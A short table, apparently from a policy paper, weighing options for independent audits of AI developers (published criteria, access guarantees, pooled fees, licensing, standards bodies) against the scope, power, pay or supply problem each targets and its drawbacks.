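| Published criteria | Scope | Developers can prepare for the tests, and criteria go out of date |
| Guaranteed access and publication | Scope and power | Secrets may leak, and more readers may sue the auditor |
| Removal only for cause | Power | Poor overseers are harder to replace |
| Pooled fees | Pay | Whoever controls the pool gains power over evaluators |
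| Assigned auditors | Pay and power | Developers lose their choice of specialist, and low fees cause delays |
| Grants for new evaluators | Supply | Training takes years, and evaluators may depend on the funder |
| State registration or federal licensing | Scope, and supply if enough firms qualify | Entry rules may leave too few firms |
| Industry standards body | Scope | Developers influence the rules that bind them |
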